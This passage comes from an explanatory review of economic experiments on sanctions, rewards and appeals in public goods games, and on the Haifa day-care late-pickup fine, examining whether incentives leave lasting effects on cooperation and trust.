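People who had received many punishment points tended to contribute less after withdrawal, and people who had received many reward points contributed more. Lefebvre and Stenger suggest that the punished players wanted to recover the money they had lost, while the rewarded players returned the favour later (delayed reciprocity). A simpler explanation is that both groups may have carried on as before, since players had punished people who gave little and rewarded people who gave a lot.

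To separate these explanations, Lefebvre and Stenger estimated how points received affected later contributions among people who had originally contributed the same amount. For monetary punishment, each additional point changed a person's predicted later contribution by

0.117 − 0.024 × (own average contribution in rounds 1–15)

The estimated effect of each punishment point on later contributions is positive for people who had averaged less than about 5 tokens and negative for everyone else. Someone who had averaged 2 tokens would give slightly more later for each point received, while someone who had averaged 15 would give about a quarter of a token less. Punishment may therefore have disciplined free-riders and discouraged people who were already contributing. Lefebvre and Stenger write that high contributors who were punished anyway gave more later, but the negative sign in their estimates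 contradicts this.

The estimates for disapproval show the opposite pattern. People who received more disapproval later contributed less if they had averaged less than about 11 tokens, and more if they had averaged more. Approval was associated with higher later contributions among people who had averaged more than about 4.5 tokens, but monetary reward only among those who had averaged about 18 or more. This is weak evidence for delayed reciprocity among generous players, because players did not assign points at random. People who received many rewards were usually in groups with friendly members, where they would have had good reason to keep contributing even if they felt no gratitude.

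### Shorter, longer and uncertain phases

A longer period of rewards might give people more time to form a habit. To test this, Lefebvre and Stenger gave five groups of four people monetary rewards for ten rounds and another five groups the same rewards for 20 rounds. In the 15 ordinary rounds that followed, both sets of groups contributed significantly more than the control groups. The lasting effect did not seem to depend on the length of the reward phase, although an experiment with five groups per condition could detect only a large difference. Lefebvre and Stenger did not vary the length of the punishment phase.

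In five further groups, players had rewards for 15 rounds but did not know how many rounds would follow. These groups contributed less than the other reward groups both before and after withdrawal, and after withdrawal their contributions did not differ significantly from those of the control groups. This is some evidence against the idea that selfish players kept cooperation going to benefit from the others' contributions, because such players should have contributed for longer when they could not tell which round was the last. But these groups also contributed less while the rewards were available, so they may just have been less cooperative.

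### A second experiment, with a recommendation

Nakagawa, Lefebvre and Stenger (2022), in *Long-lasting effects of incentives and social preference*, ran the same game again in Strasbourg with 120 new participants. The groups played five rounds without an incentive, then ten with one, then 15 without. Before round 6 they did not know that an incentive was coming, but they then learned when it would end. Ten groups used monetary punishment and ten used approval points, under the same rules as before. In every round, players in the remaining ten groups saw a red message in a blinking frame that it was best for them and their group if each contributed all 20 tokens. They had to click to acknowledge it before continuing.

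The table shows average group totals, in tokens out of a possible 80, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Incentive | Before (rounds 1–5) | During (rounds 6–15) | After (rounds 16–30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary punishment | 21.5 (14.8) | 59.0 (23.4) | 30.5 (32.5) |
| Approval | 21.5 (17.1) | 43.1 (22.6) | 27.2 (25.1) |
| Recommendation | 19.9 (10.1) | 35.1 (22.2) | 20.5 (20.5) |

The recommendation raised contributions the least, although the researchers had expected it to raise them the most because a message had worked better than punishment in earlier research. After they withdrew it, contributions in these groups returned almost exactly to where they had started.

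After punishment, groups split between high and low contributions, and few settled near the average total of 30.5 tokens. Group totals can only range from 0 to 80, so with that mean their standard deviation could be at most about 39, which would require every group to contribute either everything or nothing. The actual standard deviation was 32.5, not far below this maximum. Nakagawa and colleagues also found many contributions of zero and many of all 20 tokens in these rounds.

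The fairness model described earlier predicts this kind of split. While punishment lasts, groups that include someone who does not mind earning more than the others can contribute as much as other groups. Once punishment ends, a single such member is enough to end cooperation in the group.

Players' beliefs also fit this explanation. In every round, Nakagawa and colleagues paid players for accurately predicting what the others would contribute on average. The correlation between players' predictions and their own contributions was 0.90 in the punishment groups, 0.80 in the approval groups and 0.74 in the recommendation groups. Players may have partly expected others to act as they did, so the correlations don't prove that expectations caused the contributions.

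### Results by type of player

Before the main game, Nakagawa and colleagues classified participants with the strategy method described earlier. Twenty-six were free-riders, whose schedules averaged less than 10 percent of the endowment. Another 45 were strong conditional cooperators, who came close to matching what the others gave, and 36 were weak conditional cooperators, whose contributions rose less closely with the others'. The remaining 13 fitted none of these types. The next table shows each type's average contribution before, during and after the incentive, in tokens out of 20.

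| Type of player | Monetary punishment | Approval | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong conditional cooperators | 6.6 → 14.1 → 7.9 | 8.4 → 13.3 → 9.7 | 6.9 → 11.2 → 6.0 |
| Weak conditional cooperators | 6.2 → 16.2 → 9.3 | 4.2 → 9.8 → 5.0 | 3.4 → 6.0 → 2.7 |
| Free-riders | 3.3 → 14.6 → 6.1 | 3.1 → 8.2 → 6.2 | 1.7 → 5.9 → 5.0 |

While players could punish each other, all types contributed about the same amount. Group members could therefore learn almost nothing from these contributions about who would have given willingly. Even after punishment ended, the contributions of free-riders and strong conditional cooperators did not differ significantly. The behaviour of the rest of the group seems to have mattered more than a player's own type.

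The recommendation's lasting effect on free-riders, which Nakagawa and colleagues emphasize, is a fragile result. Free-riders gave about 3 tokens more after the incentive than before it in all three conditions (2.8 after punishment, 3.1 after approval and 3.4 after the recommendation). The recommendation stands out in their analysis because they compared free-riders with strong conditional cooperators, who gave less after the recommendation than before it. Only seven free-riders saw the recommendation, and when the three incentives were compared directly, their lasting effects on free-riders did not differ significantly (p = 0.34).

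The claim that approval backfired on weak conditional cooperators has a similar problem. Their average contribution rose from 4.2 tokens before the approval phase to 5.0 after it, though this was a smaller increase than among strong conditional cooperators.

Participants filled in the strategy-method schedule again at the end of the session, and their answers had changed little. If punishment had taught free-riders to value contributing for its own sake, they should have entered higher contributions in the second schedule, which applied to a single round with a new group. Their extra contributions after punishment was withdrawn more likely came from expecting the others to contribute more or from trying to keep them contributing.

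### Why the simple tests and the regressions disagree

In simple comparisons, contributions after the incentive was withdrawn did not differ significantly from those before it was introduced for punishment (p = 0.15) or the recommendation (p = 0.38), and the difference was borderline for approval (p = 0.06). But when Nakagawa and colleagues used regressions that allow for a steady decline over time, contributions were significantly higher after withdrawal than before the incentive in all three conditions.

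The size of the assumed decline explains most of this conflict. The regressions use a scale that can run below zero, to allow for the many players who contributed nothing. For punishment, the estimated lasting effect on this scale is 17.2 tokens, and the estimated decline is 0.72 tokens a round. The rounds after withdrawal came 20 rounds later, on average, than those before the incentive, so the regression includes an expected decline of

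20 × 0.72 = 14.4 tokens

Without this adjustment, contributions were only 2.8 tokens higher after punishment than before it, 1.0 token higher after approval, and 1.7 tokens lower after the recommendation. These differences are much closer to the results of the simple tests. The large effects in the regressions depend on assuming that contributions would otherwise have kept falling at the same rate for all 30 rounds.

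That assumption is doubtful because the game was interrupted after round 5 for new instructions. Contributions had fallen from 36 percent of the endowment in round 1 to 15 percent in round 5, possibly because players knew that this part would soon end. Restarting the game could have raised contributions even without an incentive, and the rise would have appeared in the regressions as an effect of the incentive. There may have been another restart effect after round 15, when free-riders' contributions spiked just after the recommendation disappeared, although nothing about their payoffs had changed.

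The simple tests overstate the amount of evidence because they treat every round played by a group as a separate observation, although rounds played by the same group are not independent. Ten groups per condition therefore count as 150 observations after withdrawal. Even with this inflated count, the tests showed no clear lasting effect. But the researchers' own analysis showed that ten groups per condition were too few to detect moderate effects reliably, so the tests may have missed a real effect.

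The 2022 experiment also had no control group. The control groups in the first Strasbourg experiment are a rough substitute, because they played the same game in the same city. Those groups contributed a total of about 12 tokens in rounds 16 to 30, compared with 30.5 after punishment, 27.2 after approval and 20.5 after the recommendation. But in their first 15 rounds they had contributed about 29, nearly the same as the groups that had just lost punishment. To separate a lasting effect from a restart, the 2022 experiment would have needed groups that also paused for instructions after round 5 and then played on without any incentive.

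## Sanctions and lost trust in other group members

Punishment in Strasbourg hid which players would have contributed willingly. Some social psychologists think sanctions also damage trust. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006), in *Undermining trust and cooperation*, argue that a sanction leads people to think others act out of self-interest, so that after it ends they trust each other less than if they had never had one. Most experiments on this claim use central sanctions instead of peer punishment.

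### How a penalty changes the explanation of others' cooperation

The argument depends on attribution, the way people explain each other's behaviour. When an action has an obvious outside cause, observers give less weight to causes within the person. Psychologists call this the discounting principle. For example, seeing a driver slow down beside a police car tells observers little about how much the driver cares about safety.

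Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) use this principle in *Unintended Consequences of Cooperation Inducing and Maintaining Mechanisms in Public Goods Dilemmas* to explain how a sanction could damage trust. People expect others to keep contributing after a penalty ends if they attribute the contributions to goodwill, but not if they attribute them to the penalty.

However, discounting explains only why people gain no trust under a sanction. If contributions made under threat reveal nothing about the others, trust should stay where it was at the start. For trust to fall below that level, the sanction itself has to suggest something bad about the group. A player might reason, for example, that nobody would have introduced a fine unless the group needed one. (Economists have a statistical account of what people learn under fines, which a later section describes.)

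### Trust after the sanction is removed

To test their argument, Mulder and colleagues developed a design they call "Removing The Sanction". Some participants decide how much to contribute while there is a sanction on free-riding, and again after it is removed. The researchers compare them with a control group. *Exploring Undermining Cooperation Effect of Punishment in Social Dilemma Contexts* (Mizuno and Shimizu, 2023) reports that participants played only one round with the sanction and one without it.

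Across three experiments, people who had experienced the sanction trusted their fellow group members less than people who had not. The effect on cooperation was less consistent. By Chen and colleagues' account, groups contributed no less after the sanction was removed than groups that had never faced one, even though they trusted each other less. But when Mulder and colleagues manipulated how much participants trusted each other at the outset, the sanction reduced cooperation among participants whose initial trust was high.

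Participants received no feedback on what the others had contributed, so their loss of trust must have come from conclusions they drew from the sanction itself, or from imagining how others would respond to it. They cannot have been reacting to seeing others stop cooperating, or discounting cooperation they had observed.

A simple example shows why the harm would appear mainly where trust had been high. Suppose people contribute what they expect others to contribute, and a past sanction halves this expectation. Someone who would have expected 16 tokens now gives 8, while someone who would have expected 2 gives 1. A one-token loss is hard to detect in an experiment, and a slight habit of contributing would cancel it. If this is right, a penalty does the most damage in groups that were already cooperating well and needed it least.

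In *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations*, a book chapter on several of their studies, Mulder, van Dijk and De Cremer (2006) also report that the harm depends on how much people initially trust the other members, how much they trust the authority that imposes the sanction, and how they regard authorities in general.

### Pessimism after a fine that left payoffs unchanged

An earlier experiment at Leiden University comes closer to isolating the effect of merely having a sanction. In *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* (2005), Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues gave 124 students ten chips each and told them they were in groups of four. If the group contributed at least 30 chips, it earned a bonus of 60 guilders, split equally among the members regardless of what each had given. Members also kept the value of any chips they had not contributed. If the group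 reached exactly 30 chips with equal contributions, each member would earn 17.50 guilders, compared with 10 if nobody contributed.

For half the participants, each chip they kept was worth 1 guilder. For the others, it was worth 1.25 guilders, but they paid a fine of 0.25 guilders on it. Participants had the same incentives in both versions and contributed about the same amount, 7.74 chips on average. Any difference in how they saw the group afterwards must therefore have come from the presence of a fine.

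After the game, participants rated the chance that a group would earn the bonus in a future round, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high).

| Participants' experience | Future round without a fine | Future round with a fine |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | 4.28 | 5.39 |
| Fine | 3.61 | 4.34 |

People who had experienced the fine were 0.67 points more pessimistic about the group's chances without a fine than people who had never had one, as the attribution account predicts. But they were also 1.05 points more pessimistic about its chances with a fine. If they had simply concluded that others cooperate only under threat, they should have expected a future fine to make a large difference. They expected it to raise the group's chances by 0.73 points, less than the 1.11 points expected by people who had never had a fine. This pattern looks more like a generally lower opinion of the group than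 a belief that the group depends on fines.

Participants who had experienced the fine nevertheless supported having one more strongly than those who had not (4.55 versus 3.69 on a seven-point scale). The researchers had told some participants that their group had reached the bonus, some that it had failed, and the rest nothing. Participants without a fine wanted one mainly when told their group had failed, whereas those with a fine wanted to keep it whatever they had been told. Mulder and colleagues conclude that a sanction creates its own need and may be hard to reverse. A general preference for keeping existing rules could also explain the support, though not the pessimism. The researchers never withdrew the sanction, so the experiment measured what people expected to happen without it, not how they would have behaved.

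### Fines and bonuses removed in Hong Kong

Chen and colleagues suspected that sanctions would also damage cooperation if people could see what the others did. In their first experiment, 160 students in Hong Kong played in groups of four for ten rounds. Each student had ten points per round, and every point contributed gave each group member half a point. After each round, the students saw every member's contribution. Twelve groups never faced a sanction. The other 28 had either a fine or a bonus for the first five rounds. The fine took six points from anyone who contributed fewer than five, and the bonus gave six points to the highest contributor.

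Contributions in the fine and bonus groups, which the researchers analysed together, fell from 5.55 points while the sanctions applied to 3.86 after their removal. The control groups contributed 5.34 points in the same later rounds, so here the sanctions left cooperation below the control level.

The statistical test of this difference adjusts for how much each group gave in the first five rounds, when sanctions influenced contributions in all but the control groups. This is a weakness, because the test compares groups that gave 6 points under a fine with groups that gave 6 points freely, and the unfined groups probably had more cooperative members to begin with. However, the unadjusted averages also differ by about 1.5 points, so the adjustment cannot have produced the whole result.

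### Fines, bonuses and an appeal in a simulated workplace

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues compared sanctions with a moral appeal. They asked 128 students at an American university to imagine working from home for a web company that was translating pages into Hungarian. On each of 15 working days, divided into three weeks, participants chose how to split ten hours between their group's project and their own. Hours on the group project paid double, but the four members shared that pay equally, so the task was a public goods game.

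There was no intervention in the first week. In the second, eight groups faced a fine of 25 hours for whoever had contributed least on a randomly chosen day, and eight others had a bonus of 25 hours for whoever had contributed most. Another eight received an email from their supervisor that explained the dilemma, stressed the importance of group work and expressed confidence in the members. The remaining eight were the control groups. Before the third week, participants in the fine and bonus groups learned that management had removed these incentives.

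Participants saw each other's contributions only at the end of each week. After seeing the second week's contributions, they answered five questions about their trust in the other group members, such as whether they could rely on them to do their share. The table shows average daily hours for the group project and average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Trust after week 2 |
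|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 3.89 | 5.96 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| Bonus | 5.00 | 6.12 | 3.50 | 3.09 |
| Appeal | 5.34 | 6.28 | 5.01 | 3.72 |
| Control | 4.89 | 4.58 | 3.03 | 3.34 |

This time the sanctions did not leave cooperation below the control level. In the third week, the fine and bonus groups together averaged 3.07 hours and the control groups 3.03. Between weeks 1 and 3, contributions fell by 1.38 hours in the sanctioned groups and by 1.86 in the control groups, so ordinary decay is enough to explain the sanctioned groups' decline. Chen and colleagues nevertheless take that decline as evidence that sanctions undermined people's natural inclination to cooperate.

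The trust ratings support the attribution account better. Members of groups with a fine or bonus had just seen each other contribute more than control group members did, yet they trusted each other less, as would be expected if they attributed the others' hours to the incentive. However, Chen and colleagues tested the sanctioned groups against the appeal and control groups combined, and the appeal probably raised trust. Compared with the control groups alone, trust was only 0.36 points lower. Participants also answered the questionnaire after learning who had won or lost 25 hours, which may have caused some resentment.

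Attribution gives no obvious reason why a bonus should do less harm than a fine, since both give people an outside reason to contribute. Trust was slightly lower after the fine than after the bonus, but eight groups per condition are too few for this difference to mean much. *The detrimental effects of sanctions on intragroup trust* (Irwin, Mulder and Simpson, 2014) directly compares punishments with rewards. Mizuno and Shimizu cite it among the studies showing that punishment can undermine trust.

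Appeal groups gave the most in the third week, about two hours a day more than the control groups, although this difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). Chen and colleagues conclude that cooperation induced by the appeal lasted, because it did not decline significantly from the second week. But the decline in the control groups was not significant either, and it was slightly larger (1.55 hours compared with 1.27). With only eight groups, even a fairly large decline could fail to reach significance. The appeal groups had also been the most cooperative before they received the email.

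The appeal is also hard to compare with the sanctions because management announced the end of the fine and the bonus, but nobody retracted the emailed appeal. Participants could still remember its arguments in the third week and had no reason to think they no longer applied. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an appeal, unlike a sanction, may be impossible to remove.

### What the mediation test can establish

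Chen and colleagues used a mediation test to check whether trust explained the differences in the third week. A mediation test splits the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through some intermediate factor and a part that does not:

total effect = direct effect + *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the treatment's effect on trust, and *b* is the increase in later contributions associated with one more point of trust among groups that had the same treatment. If the treatment affects later contributions only through trust, the direct effect is zero.

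Third-week contributions differed between the three conditions (sanction, appeal and control), though the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.06). Trust also differed between conditions, and groups with more trust contributed more. When the researchers included trust and condition in the same analysis, trust still predicted contributions but condition no longer did.

These results are compatible with trust as the cause, but they don't prove it. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned groups to conditions, so the differences between conditions give a fair estimate of *a*. But they didn't randomly assign trust, so *b* may reflect something else. Groups with more generous members would trust each other more and contribute more even if trust had no effect on contributions. Participants had also seen two weeks of contributions before they rated their trust, so the ratings may largely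 reflect how well the group was already doing. And with 32 groups, the study could have missed a direct effect.

The test also provides little information about sanctions, because sanctioned and control groups contributed the same in the third week. The differences between conditions came almost entirely from the appeal, and Chen and colleagues conclude that trust mediated the appeal's effect. If trust was lower after sanctions, either the loss was too small to affect contributions or something else, such as habit, made up for it.

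### A repetition in Japan

Mizuno and Shimizu tried to reproduce the harm found in Hong Kong. They had found no such harm in an earlier experiment, but their groups had played five rounds before punishment began, and members might have kept their trust because they had already seen each other contribute voluntarily. In the new experiment, punishment therefore applied from the start. They preregistered the prediction that contributions would fall below the control level after punishment was removed.

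Two hundred students at a Japanese university played online in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. Each student had 20 points a round, and each point contributed gave every member half a point. In half the groups, during the first five rounds, anyone who contributed fewer than ten points lost 12. Contributions in these groups averaged 14.12 points while the punishment applied and 7.67 afterwards, compared with 8.51 and then 5.72 in the control groups.

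After punishment was removed, the previously punished groups gave more than the control groups, contrary to the prediction, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about half a point below the control level to about 4.5 points above it, so a substantial loss of cooperation is unlikely in this setting. In the first round without punishment, before anyone had seen how the others would respond, the previously punished groups gave about 10 points and the control groups between 7 and 8.

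The results from Japan and Hong Kong may conflict because the control groups cooperated at different levels. They gave 53 percent of their endowment in Hong Kong and 28 percent in Japan, so a sanction had less goodwill to damage in Japan. This would fit the finding that sanctions reduced cooperation where trust had been high, as well as Chen and colleagues' second experiment, where the control groups gave only 30 percent in the last week. But Mizuno and Shimizu put the control level in the first of the 2006 experiments at 56 percent, so sanctions do not always do harm where the control group is cooperative.

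People's responses to the fines suggest another explanation. In Japan, contributing ten points cost a player five and avoided a fine of 12, so someone who cared only about money would have given exactly ten. The average contribution was four points higher, which gave members good evidence that some of them were contributing for other reasons. In Hong Kong, the fine made five points the best choice for a selfish player, and the average contribution across fines and bonuses was only 5.55. Members had therefore seen little generosity beyond what the incentives could explain. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the Hong Kong average doesn't separate fines from bonuses.

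### Does trust fall before others stop cooperating?

Trust could fall because of the sanction itself or because people see others stop contributing once it is gone. The experiments described so far support the first explanation, because participants had not seen others stop contributing after a sanction was withdrawn. Those in the 2006 experiments had no feedback, those in Leiden rated their chances without any withdrawal, and those in Chen and colleagues' second experiment rated their trust before the week without sanctions.

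*Maintaining cooperation through vertical communication of trust when removing sanctions* (Posten, Uğurlar and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments that also removed the influence of others' behaviour, with 2,823 American participants recruited online. Participants played one round of a public goods game with a sanction and then at least one more, in most conditions without it. They joined a new random group each round and learned nothing about the results until the end. Contributions still fell when the sanction ended.

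In the first experiment, the researchers fined one randomly chosen member of each group 1.6 tokens for every token that member had kept. The expected fine for keeping a token was 0.4 tokens, less than the one token a player gained by keeping it, so a purely selfish player would have kept everything with or without the fine. When the researchers removed the fine, they told some participants, "We trust that most people invest sufficiently." They told others that they did not trust people to do so, and gave the rest no explanation.

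People who received the message of trust contributed more in the second round than either of the other groups. The message worked the same way whether an outsider or peers had done the punishing. Across the four main experiments, contributions were on average 25 percent higher with the message than when punishment was removed without an explanation. In the fourth experiment, people who received the message contributed about as much as people who still faced punishment, and they remained more cooperative in a third round.

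Because researchers assigned the messages at random, these experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation would be that an authority's statements about the group affect cooperation. They are weaker evidence that trust is the reason, because participants rated their trust after deciding how much to contribute and may have chosen ratings that justified their decision. The message could also have reminded them of a norm, since it implied that a certain amount was enough to invest.

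In the three experiments that compared all three messages, people who heard nothing contributed about as much as people who heard that the researchers distrusted them. Posten and colleagues infer that a sanction by itself leads people to expect that others will not cooperate without it. This is plausible, but every participant had faced a sanction, and people who never had might have expected just as little cooperation from strangers.

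Feedback may still reduce cooperation further once the sanction is gone, because people who see contributions fall have good reason to lower their expectations again. But contributions also decay in control groups, whose members lose trust for the same reason. Seeing others cut back can therefore push cooperation below the control level only if contributions fall faster or further after a sanction than they do in control groups. In Japan, where players did have feedback, contributions evidently did not fall faster or further.

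### How long an appeal keeps working

Chen and colleagues followed the appeal groups for only five decisions after the week of the email. Longer experiments at the University of Auckland suggest that appeals weaken with time even if the experimenter keeps repeating them. In *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, Ananish Chaudhuri and Tirnud Paichayontvijit gave players ten tokens a round. After ten ordinary rounds, some groups received a written message asking everyone to contribute all ten tokens, which would benefit everyone.

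In the first experiment, the experimenter read the message aloud before every remaining round. Among groups that stayed together, average earnings imply contributions of about 9 tokens in round 11 and 3 to 4 in the final round, round 20. In a second experiment with 30 rounds, the experimenter repeated the message every four rounds, and contributions fell from 9–10 tokens to 2–3. With peer punishment, by contrast, earnings in fixed groups started low, partly because punishing costs money, but by round 30 they were higher than in the groups with the message.

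In the Auckland experiments, both the message and the punishment lasted until the game ended, so the experiments do not test withdrawal. But they make it risky to treat the third week of Chen and colleagues' experiment as evidence of lasting cooperation, because the appeal's effect may still have been in the early part of its decline. When experimenters in Strasbourg withdrew a similar recommendation, contributions returned almost exactly to their starting level.

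## A fine for late parents at day-care centres in Haifa

Most of the sanctions described so far raised cooperation while they lasted. But when day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, and they went on doing so after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) reported the experiment in *A Fine is a Price*, and it has become one of the best-known examples in research on crowding out. Textbooks such as CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* teach it as evidence that past experience can strongly affect people's concern for others.

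### Twenty weeks at ten centres

The experiment ran from January to June 1998 at ten private centres in the same part of the city. Each had about 35 children aged one to four and closed at 16:00. The contract did not state what would happen if parents came later. A teacher waited with the child as part of the job, and parents rarely arrived after 16:30.

For the first four weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini only recorded how many parents came late. At the start of week 5, six randomly selected centres posted a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. Babysitters earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine was about the price of half an hour's care. Parents paid it to the owner with their monthly fee, and the teacher who had waited received nothing extra. At the start of week 17, another notice cancelled the fine without giving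 a reason. The other four centres, the control group, never had a fine.

The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the weekly counts that Gneezy and Rustichini report.

| Period | Fined centres | Control centres |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First weeks of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Rest of the fine (weeks 9–16) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
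| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

A centre with 34 children has about 170 pick-ups in a five-day week, so the share of late pick-ups at the fined centres rose from about 5 percent to about 11 percent.

Ten centres is a small sample, but the results were consistent. Between the first four weeks and the last four, lateness rose at all six fined centres and at none of the four control centres. If the fine had made no difference, the chance of randomly assigning it to the six centres with the largest increases would have been 1 in 210.

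### Why the weeks after the fine matter most

While the fine was in force, it may have deterred some parents and encouraged others, and the counts show only the net result. After week 16, parents again paid nothing for being late, as at the control centres. Any remaining difference must therefore come from changes the fine had made to parents' motives, beliefs or habits. The fined centres had two fewer late arrivals a week than the control centres at the start and over ten more at the end.

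This result is the opposite of persistence, but it is not necessarily evidence of crowding out. Gneezy and Rustichini offer several explanations and conclude that they cannot tell from their data which of the main ones is correct.

### An obligation that became a purchase

Before the fine, parents may have seen the waiting teacher as a generous person whose patience they should not abuse. The fine could have turned the waiting into a service they could buy as often as they liked without feeling guilty.

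By itself, this explanation predicts that lateness will fall when the fine ends, because the teacher is again waiting for free. Gneezy and Rustichini therefore add a rule, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." Parents who still regarded the extra care as a product should then have used more of it when its price dropped to zero, but lateness hardly changed after the fine ended.

Suppose, for example, that parents dislike the guilt of being late as much as losing 25 shekels, and that the fine reduces this guilt to the equivalent of 5. The guilt and the 10-shekel fine then add up to 15 shekels, so parents for whom being late is worth 20 start coming late. If the guilt stays at 5 after the fine ends, parents for whom it is worth only 10 should start coming late too. Lateness could have stayed level because there were few such parents, or because guilt had partly recovered, to about 15 shekels.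 In the second case, the fine did less lasting damage than the counts suggest.

Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup tested the purchase explanation directly in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (2019). They paid participants in advance for a task. Anyone who failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some participants faced no fine for this, some had to pay the partner a low fine, and others had to pay the partner a fine in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three treatments. However, fines reduced performance among participants classified as caring about others and raised it among the more selfish. When the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, so that it no longer looked like compensation, it raised performance among those who cared about others.

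This supports the idea that people can treat a fine as payment for permission, at least when it goes to the person they have let down. The Haifa fine went to the owner, who had the contract with the parents, but the teachers were the ones kept waiting. In an earlier draft, also titled *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) consider whether parents thought the teachers were getting the money. They doubt it, partly because lateness stayed high after the fine was removed and there was no money to pass on.

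### A sign that nothing worse would happen

Parents may instead have stayed punctual at first because they feared consequences the contract did not specify, such as losing their child's place. They then learned from the fine that lateness would cost them only 10 shekels.

Gneezy and Rustichini describe this with a model in which some owners are severe and can exclude a child, while others are mild and can only impose a fine. Parents do not know which type they face. Each unit of lateness is worth *v* to a parent, and *v* is larger than the fine *f*. Before the fine, parents keep their lateness just low enough that neither type of owner finds it worthwhile to act. When an owner introduces a fine, they conclude that she is mild. A unit of lateness now brings them

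*v* − *f* > 0

so they come as late as they can. Removing the fine raises their gain to *v*, but they cannot be any later than they already are. The model therefore predicts no change after withdrawal, which matches the data. This exact match depends on assuming that being late is worth more than the fine to every parent. If it were worth less to some of them, those parents would start coming late once the fine ended.

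### Lateness that spread between parents

When one parent is late, the teacher has to stay, so a second late parent causes hardly any extra trouble. Gneezy and Rustichini point out that a centre could therefore remain for a long time with almost everyone punctual, or with many parents late. Seeing other parents arrive late may also change what people consider acceptable. Under either explanation, lateness should stay high after the fine ends, because parents still see each other arriving late.

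This helps explain why lateness lasted but not why it began, since a fine gives nobody an obvious reason to be the first to come late. It probably has to be combined with one of the other explanations.

### What the weekly counts can separate

The four weeks after the fine was withdrawn rule out a quick return of the old obligation, but not a slow one. Gneezy and Rustichini doubt that it would have returned slowly, because parents had taken only two or three weeks to double their lateness, so four weeks should have been enough to reverse it. However, people may lose a norm faster than they regain it, which is how Deschamps and Pénin (2014) interpret the result in *La construction d'une sanction*.

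The weeks just after the fine began are more informative. Late arrivals at the fined centres averaged 6.5 per centre in week 5, their lowest figure of the whole experiment, and then rose to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2. This gradual rise fits parents who were cautiously testing how the centre would react, or copying each other. It fits less well with the idea that the notice immediately made parents see lateness as something they could buy, because late arrivals should then have jumped in week 5. However, some parents may have taken time to notice the fine or to find a reason to use the extra time.

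Parents who enrolled after the fine ended could provide a better test of why lateness persisted, because they would never have paid for lateness or learned from the fine that the owner was mild. They should be punctual at first if either experience was the cause, but should soon copy other parents if lateness had become normal. However, the weekly counts do not separate new families from old ones.

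### Theories of crowding out

In a 2012 survey of economic experiments on incentives, Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes distinguish effects on people's motives that depend on an incentive being present from lasting changes in what people value. Only the lasting changes should still matter once the incentive is withdrawn. Most theories of crowding out start from the idea that incentives make people feel controlled, change how they see the situation, or reveal bad news.

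Resentment of control does not easily explain why parents in Haifa kept coming late in the last four weeks, after the centres had cancelled the fine. People who feel controlled may cooperate less to assert their independence, so a parent might come late in protest at a fine. But this parent would have little reason to continue once the fine had ended.

An incentive can also change how people understand a decision. *What makes a sanction “stick”?* (2012) cites Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) for the idea that a sanction can make an ethical choice look like a business choice. People then weigh what they gain and lose by cooperating instead of asking whether it is right, and a weak sanction may make them cooperate less than no sanction would. Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar pattern with rewards when they gave students 50 questions from an intelligence test. All the students received 60 shekels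 for taking part, and some were also promised 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer. Those promised 0.10 shekels performed worse than every other group, including the students who were told nothing about payment for answers.

Like the experiments at Purdue and Lyon, a test in the 2012 article compared fines with disapproval. The 84 students played a public goods game in groups of four with 4 euros each per round. In some groups, members could fine each other 1 euro at no cost to themselves, and in others they could only express disapproval. After six rounds, the experimenters pretended that a software fault had disabled the sanctions.

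| Average contribution (euros) | Fines | Disapproval | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sanctions available | 3.18 | 2.55 | 0.87 |
| After removal | 1.45 | 1.90 | 0.50 |
| Final round | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.54 |

Contributions fell much further after fines than after disapproval, as the business explanation predicts. But they did not fall below the control group's, so the fines caused no lasting harm of the kind seen in Haifa. The evidence is also weaker than the reported significance tests suggest, because the tests treat the 84 students as independent although the students played in only 21 groups.

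In Strasbourg, by contrast, the benefits of disapproval faded faster than those of monetary punishment. The 2012 article suggests that the way a sanction ends could matter. Unlike a software fault, a deliberate withdrawal might imply that free-riding has become acceptable. The Haifa centres cancelled their fine without explanation, so some parents may have concluded that the owners no longer minded lateness.

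The remaining idea is that an incentive reveals bad news. In a model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2003), the person who sets an incentive knows something that the other person does not, such as how unpleasant a task is. A bonus may then suggest that the task is worse than it looked. People remember this after the bonus ends, so they may work less than if nobody had ever offered one. The loss of trust described earlier has a similar cause, except that the bad news is about other group members.

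In Haifa, parents would have learned from the fine that the owner was lenient. A purely selfish parent who had feared exclusion would then have come late more often, so lateness could have increased even if no one's wish to be considerate had weakened. If this explanation is right, the increase in lateness was not crowding out.

Laboratory evidence on employment contracts also shows that behaviour can change without much change in motives. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) reports eight experiments in which one participant offered another a wage and the other chose how much effort to make. Voluntary cooperation remained lower even after incentives were abolished, mostly because wages were lower. Workers were about as willing as before to return a given wage with effort.

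### Doubts about the data and a second study

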